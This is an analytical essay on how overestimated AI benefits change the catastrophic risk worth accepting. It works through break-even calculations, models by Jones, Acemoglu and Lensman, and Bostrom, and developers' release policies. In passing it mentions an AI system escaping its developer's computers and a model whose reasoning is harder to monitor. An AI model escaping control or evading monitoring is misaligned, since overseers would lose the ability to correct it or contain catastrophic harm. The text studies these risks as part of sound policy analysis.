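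Choosing a reference class by technology alone can turn a good forecast into a bad one. American forecasts of the number of robots in 1990 had a typical realization ratio of about 0.3. Multiplying the Japanese forecast of 161,600 robots for the same year by that ratio would have given about 48,000. Japan had roughly 176,000, though that count may include some simpler machines. Japanese companies had a greater shortage of workers than American ones and had already installed many more robots.

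## Corrected benefits against severe risks from advanced AI

A department that overestimates the savings from new software loses, at worst, the money and time it spent. Some decisions about advanced AI also carry a small chance of a far larger loss, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that people can no longer control. In those decisions, the estimated benefit determines how much risk is worth taking.

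### The break-even risk

Suppose that releasing an AI system promises a benefit of 100 but has a small chance of causing a loss of 10,000. Release is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the loss multiplied by its probability, so it breaks even at a risk of 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. At a realization ratio of 0.3, the benefit is 30 and the break-even risk falls to 0.3%. A developer who puts the risk between 0.3% and 1% would choose release based on the promised benefit, but should decide against it after correcting the benefit.

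The correction also makes waiting cheaper, because a developer who waits a year gives up less.

| | Promised benefit (100) | Corrected benefit (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk worth taking | 1% | 0.3% |
| Cost of a one-year delay at a 5% discount rate | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Cut in risk that justifies the delay | 0.048 points (1 in 2,100) | 0.014 points (1 in 7,000) |

These figures are simplified. They treat a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as being as bad as losing 100 for certain, though most people would accept a certain loss of more than 100 to avoid the gamble. They also ignore that a delay would postpone any disaster along with the benefit, so the table slightly overstates the loss from waiting.

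The largest simplification is the assumption that harm doesn't depend on how many people use the system. If the ratio is 0.3 because only 30% of the expected users adopt the system, and the risk is proportional to use, the expected loss also falls by 70%. A system whose risk the developer first put at 1% would then still break even. This reasoning suits harms such as fraud or costly mistakes by AI agents, but not a pathogen that one user designs or a system that escapes from its developer's computers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of AI systems for anyone to download, treats the two kinds of harm separately. In its model, benefits and opportunistic misuse begin at release, while strategic uses can follow later.

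### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out a similar trade-off for the most extreme loss. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a share g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

g ÷ δ > v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the left side is 10 and people should use the AI. As they get richer they have more to lose, so v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

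How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt and said that the risk figures were made up. At a realization ratio below 0.6, growth would be under 6% and the left side under 6, so people should not run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

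In a second model, a one-time risk of extinction at the start is followed by growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. In one version, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. The corrected columns use Jones's formula with 30% of the extra growth and 30% of the fall in deaths.

| γ | Faster growth, as promised | Corrected | Faster growth and half the death rate, as promised | Corrected |
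|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 14% | 57% | 22% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.8% | 29% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 27% | 8.7% |

When γ is 2 or 3, losing 70% of the promised growth lowers the acceptable risk by about 40%, because the last part of a huge rise in income adds little to welfare. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, so a shortfall in health gains matters more. No earlier wave of automation came close to halving death rates, so there is no past record for correcting that benefit, the most important one in the model.

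### Gradual adoption

Jones models whether to use AI, while Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast it should spread. Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous, in which case disaster strikes after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched then can't switch back, and each of those suffers damage of one to five times its output.

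Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming. By Bayes' rule, the 20% probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40. The sectors with the least to lose should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as the estimated risk falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman took their estimate of the benefit from a 2023 forecast by Michael Chui and colleagues at McKinsey, who expected AI and other automation to add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth. Cutting the assumed benefit from 1.8 points to 0.6 shortens the best path to full adoption from almost 60 years to about 40.

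This happens because the model assumes that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Less is also lost by waiting when growth is fast, since most of the gains lie far in the future. However, the rollout starts earlier for a more powerful technology. With the same inputs, the model's formula has the first sectors switching after about nine years if the technology adds 1.8 points, and after about 18 if it adds 0.6.

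So a lower benefit estimate can favor earlier or later adoption, depending on which part of the old estimate was too high. If AI will improve more slowly than expected, and its dangers will also grow more slowly, the last sectors can adopt it sooner. If AI is less useful than expected at every date but just as dangerous, every sector should adopt it later. Faster growth also favors faster adoption where the possible damage is smaller than the output the technology produces.

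In this model, unregulated companies would adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until the risk has fallen.

### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a loss from delay that neither growth model includes, which is that people who are already alive could miss out on longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure disease and aging.

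People now have about 40 years left to live on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

An ordinary shortfall hardly changes this. If people gained only 30% of the extra years, the break-even risk would still be 91%. It would fall to 33% if AI added only 20 years. If AI had a 5% chance of curing aging and otherwise added nothing, the break-even risk would be 63%. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on a medical gain that nobody has tested even in part, and correcting it by the record of software would be nearly meaningless.

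Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting pays as long as another year of safety work saves more people, on average, than die during that year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for a risk that falls by 10% a year:

| Risk at the start | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
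| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |

These waits are probably too short. The model gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years but puts too many deaths early. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the people alive, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. At roughly the actual death rate, the same calculation gives a wait of about ten years for a 20% risk, instead of eight months.

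Bostrom considers only the interests of people now living and says that this isn't enough to decide policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to publishing the calculation in that form at all. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that it leaves out future generations, and that most people, if asked, would not accept a substantial chance of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a risk.

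### What a test is worth

Correcting the benefit also changes the option value of testing a system before release. Suppose a system has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, a year of testing catches 80% of dangerous systems, and the loss is again 10,000.

| | Benefit of 100 | Benefit of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +50 | −20 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Test for a year and release only if it passes | +86 | +19 |

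The test is worth 36 if the promised benefit is right and 19 if the corrected benefit is right, because it is compared with a different alternative in each case. The correction also raises the standard for the test. With the promised benefit of 100, a test that catches just over 5% of dangerous systems is worth the year it takes. With the corrected benefit of 30, the test must catch more than 40%, since otherwise the system isn't worth releasing even after it passes.

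On the timing of testing, Bostrom favors moving quickly to a system that is ready to launch and then pausing for months or a few years, because safety researchers would learn fastest from the real system. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), such a late pause is better than an early one only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings lose their value as models advance. Even then, a late pause leaves the intermediate models less well protected.

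Ordinary companies face a milder version of the choice. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), expecting better AI next year can make full deployment today less attractive, because a company may be unable to move systems built around the current model to the next one. A small pilot avoids most of this problem. But if a company learns a great deal from full use, that learning can outweigh the gain from waiting.

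The main objection to delay on safety grounds is that people may learn about the danger by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about it at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024) argues that if regulators learn about harms mainly by watching AI in use, faster adoption is usually better, especially when they can reverse it. Waymo's engineers, for example, found many of their cars' failures by driving them.

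How well this works depends on the type of harm. If the harm grows with use, a release to 1% of users carries 1% of the risk, so the expected loss in the example falls from 50 to 0.5. But if a single user or a single escaped copy could cause the whole loss, the small release carries much of the risk of a full one, and people might not learn of the danger until the disaster happens.

### Rare successes

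A realization ratio of 0.3 describes a typical technology, but the average can be much higher. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI delivers 0.3 times its promised benefit and a 5% chance that it delivers 50 times that benefit. The average ratio is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 50, or about 2.8. The corrected benefit in the first example would then be 280 instead of 30, and the developer could accept a risk of 2.8%. Using only the median of past projects would leave out most of the expected value.

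This is a strong objection, but Jones points out that the AI most likely to raise living standards enormously is also the most likely to threaten human survival. Evidence that a system belongs to the fortunate 5% should therefore raise estimates of both its risk and its benefit.

The objection's other weakness is that 50 times the money isn't worth 50 times as much to the people who get it. When γ is 2, Jones finds that even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. A very large gain in health or lifespan would not lose value in this way, so the objection is strongest for people who expect AI to cure diseases.

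### Overestimated risks

Forecasts of harm can be too high for the same reasons as forecasts of benefits, and when they are, people who correct only the benefits will be too cautious. If the risk estimate also has a realization ratio of 0.3, the two corrections cancel and the original decision stands. Acemoglu and Lensman's example uses a 20% chance of disaster. They took the median of about 10% from a survey of AI experts, who had no past cases to work from, and doubled it to include harms short of extinction.

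There is no set of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a correction. Forecasts of job losses from robots are a poor substitute, because a catastrophe that starts in one laboratory would depend more on what AI can do than on how widely it is used, and forecasters have recently underestimated AI's capabilities.

A run of harmless releases is also weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 comparable releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk per release is below 1%, and about 1,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.3%. No company will release that many models before the systems change too much to be comparable.

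### Competitors

A developer that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as the reason the company dropped its promise to meet its own recommended safeguards regardless of what others do. If careful developers paused alone, the policy argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, describes the result as a coordination failure, in which each developer may gain by racing even though all would be better off if everyone held back.

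The argument holds for the risk, but it applies to the benefit as well. If a rival would release an equally good system three months later, the first release only brings the benefit to society three months sooner. At a 5% discount rate, getting a lasting benefit worth 100 three months sooner is worth about 1.2, and the corrected benefit is about 0.4. A developer can't count the full benefit of its release while blaming the risk on competitors. Releasing first makes sense for society if it makes competitors' systems safer or helps people prepare for them, and the developer should have to show how it would do so.

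### AI as a normal technology

Much of the disagreement about these numbers comes from different views of what kind of technology AI is. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI resembles electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, because organizations change slowly and need reliable systems before they hand over important work. On this view, past automation is a good guide to the size and timing of the benefits. Most harms would also emerge gradually, giving people time to respond, and overestimating the benefits would mainly waste money.

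Others expect AI to take over AI research, perhaps as early as 2027 in the AI Futures Project's forecast. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of sudden jumps in capability. They suggest that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider once AI does more than half of that research. They also found that experts in the same organization who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, and that too few forecasts have reached their target dates to show whose are reliable.

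If AI does automate research, the record of slow adoption is a poor guide to how fast AI capabilities will improve, because a laboratory can speed up its own work without waiting for customers to adopt AI. The record is still relevant to how soon the benefits arrive, since factories need rebuilding, staff need training and new drugs need clinical trials. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, partly because of those trials.

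The danger could then arrive years before the gains. If the risk is immediate but the benefit comes ten years later, a promised benefit of 100 is worth 61 at a 5% discount rate, and the break-even risk falls from 1% to 0.61%. A realization ratio of 0.3 lowers it further, to 0.18%. People who think AI differs in kind from earlier automation expect it to do most of the reorganizing too, which would close the gap.

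Evidence from 2026 is compatible with such a split. METR found that AI development was speeding up at Anthropic, while finance chiefs and executives elsewhere reported small gains. Past automation may therefore be a fair guide to how soon AI's benefits will arrive but a poor one to how soon its risks will.

### Benefits in release decisions

Companies have begun to say that they weigh benefits against risks when they release a model. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it thinks a model's risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". The policy's introduction doesn't say how the company measures those benefits. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz's review of an earlier version, describes flexibility as that version's fundamental design principle.

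OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the September 3 release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. One of the overview's seven points about safety is that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The overview doesn't estimate the benefits, so a reader can't tell what gain OpenAI thought was worth the remaining risk.

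Governments have been no more specific. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model to the public in July 2026, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026), and said such arrangements should not become the long-term default. When the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter saying that this took the best models away from people defending computer systems and removed no real risk, as The Next Web reported. Their claim about the lost benefits is plausible, but they did not quantify it.

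For such short delays, the result depends on whether the benefit is postponed or lost. If a two-week delay only postpones a lasting benefit of 100, it reduces the benefit's present value by about 0.2 at a 5% discount rate, so a tiny cut in risk justifies it. But AI models don't stay ahead for long. Astra replaced GPT-5.6 as OpenAI's strongest public model within about two months. If a model would lead for ten weeks and most of its benefit comes in that time, a two-week delay loses about a fifth of that benefit. The developer's case against waiting is then much stronger, though the benefit of one short-lived model is also much smaller than the benefit of AI as a whole.

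A developer that releases a model implies a minimum benefit, even if it hasn't estimated one. Suppose it puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is $1 billion, so by releasing the model the developer implies that the world will gain at least that much from having it now instead of later. If actual gains have been 30% of those predicted in similar forecasts, the forecast gain should be at least $3.3 billion. Publishing that figure, with a date, would let outsiders check it.
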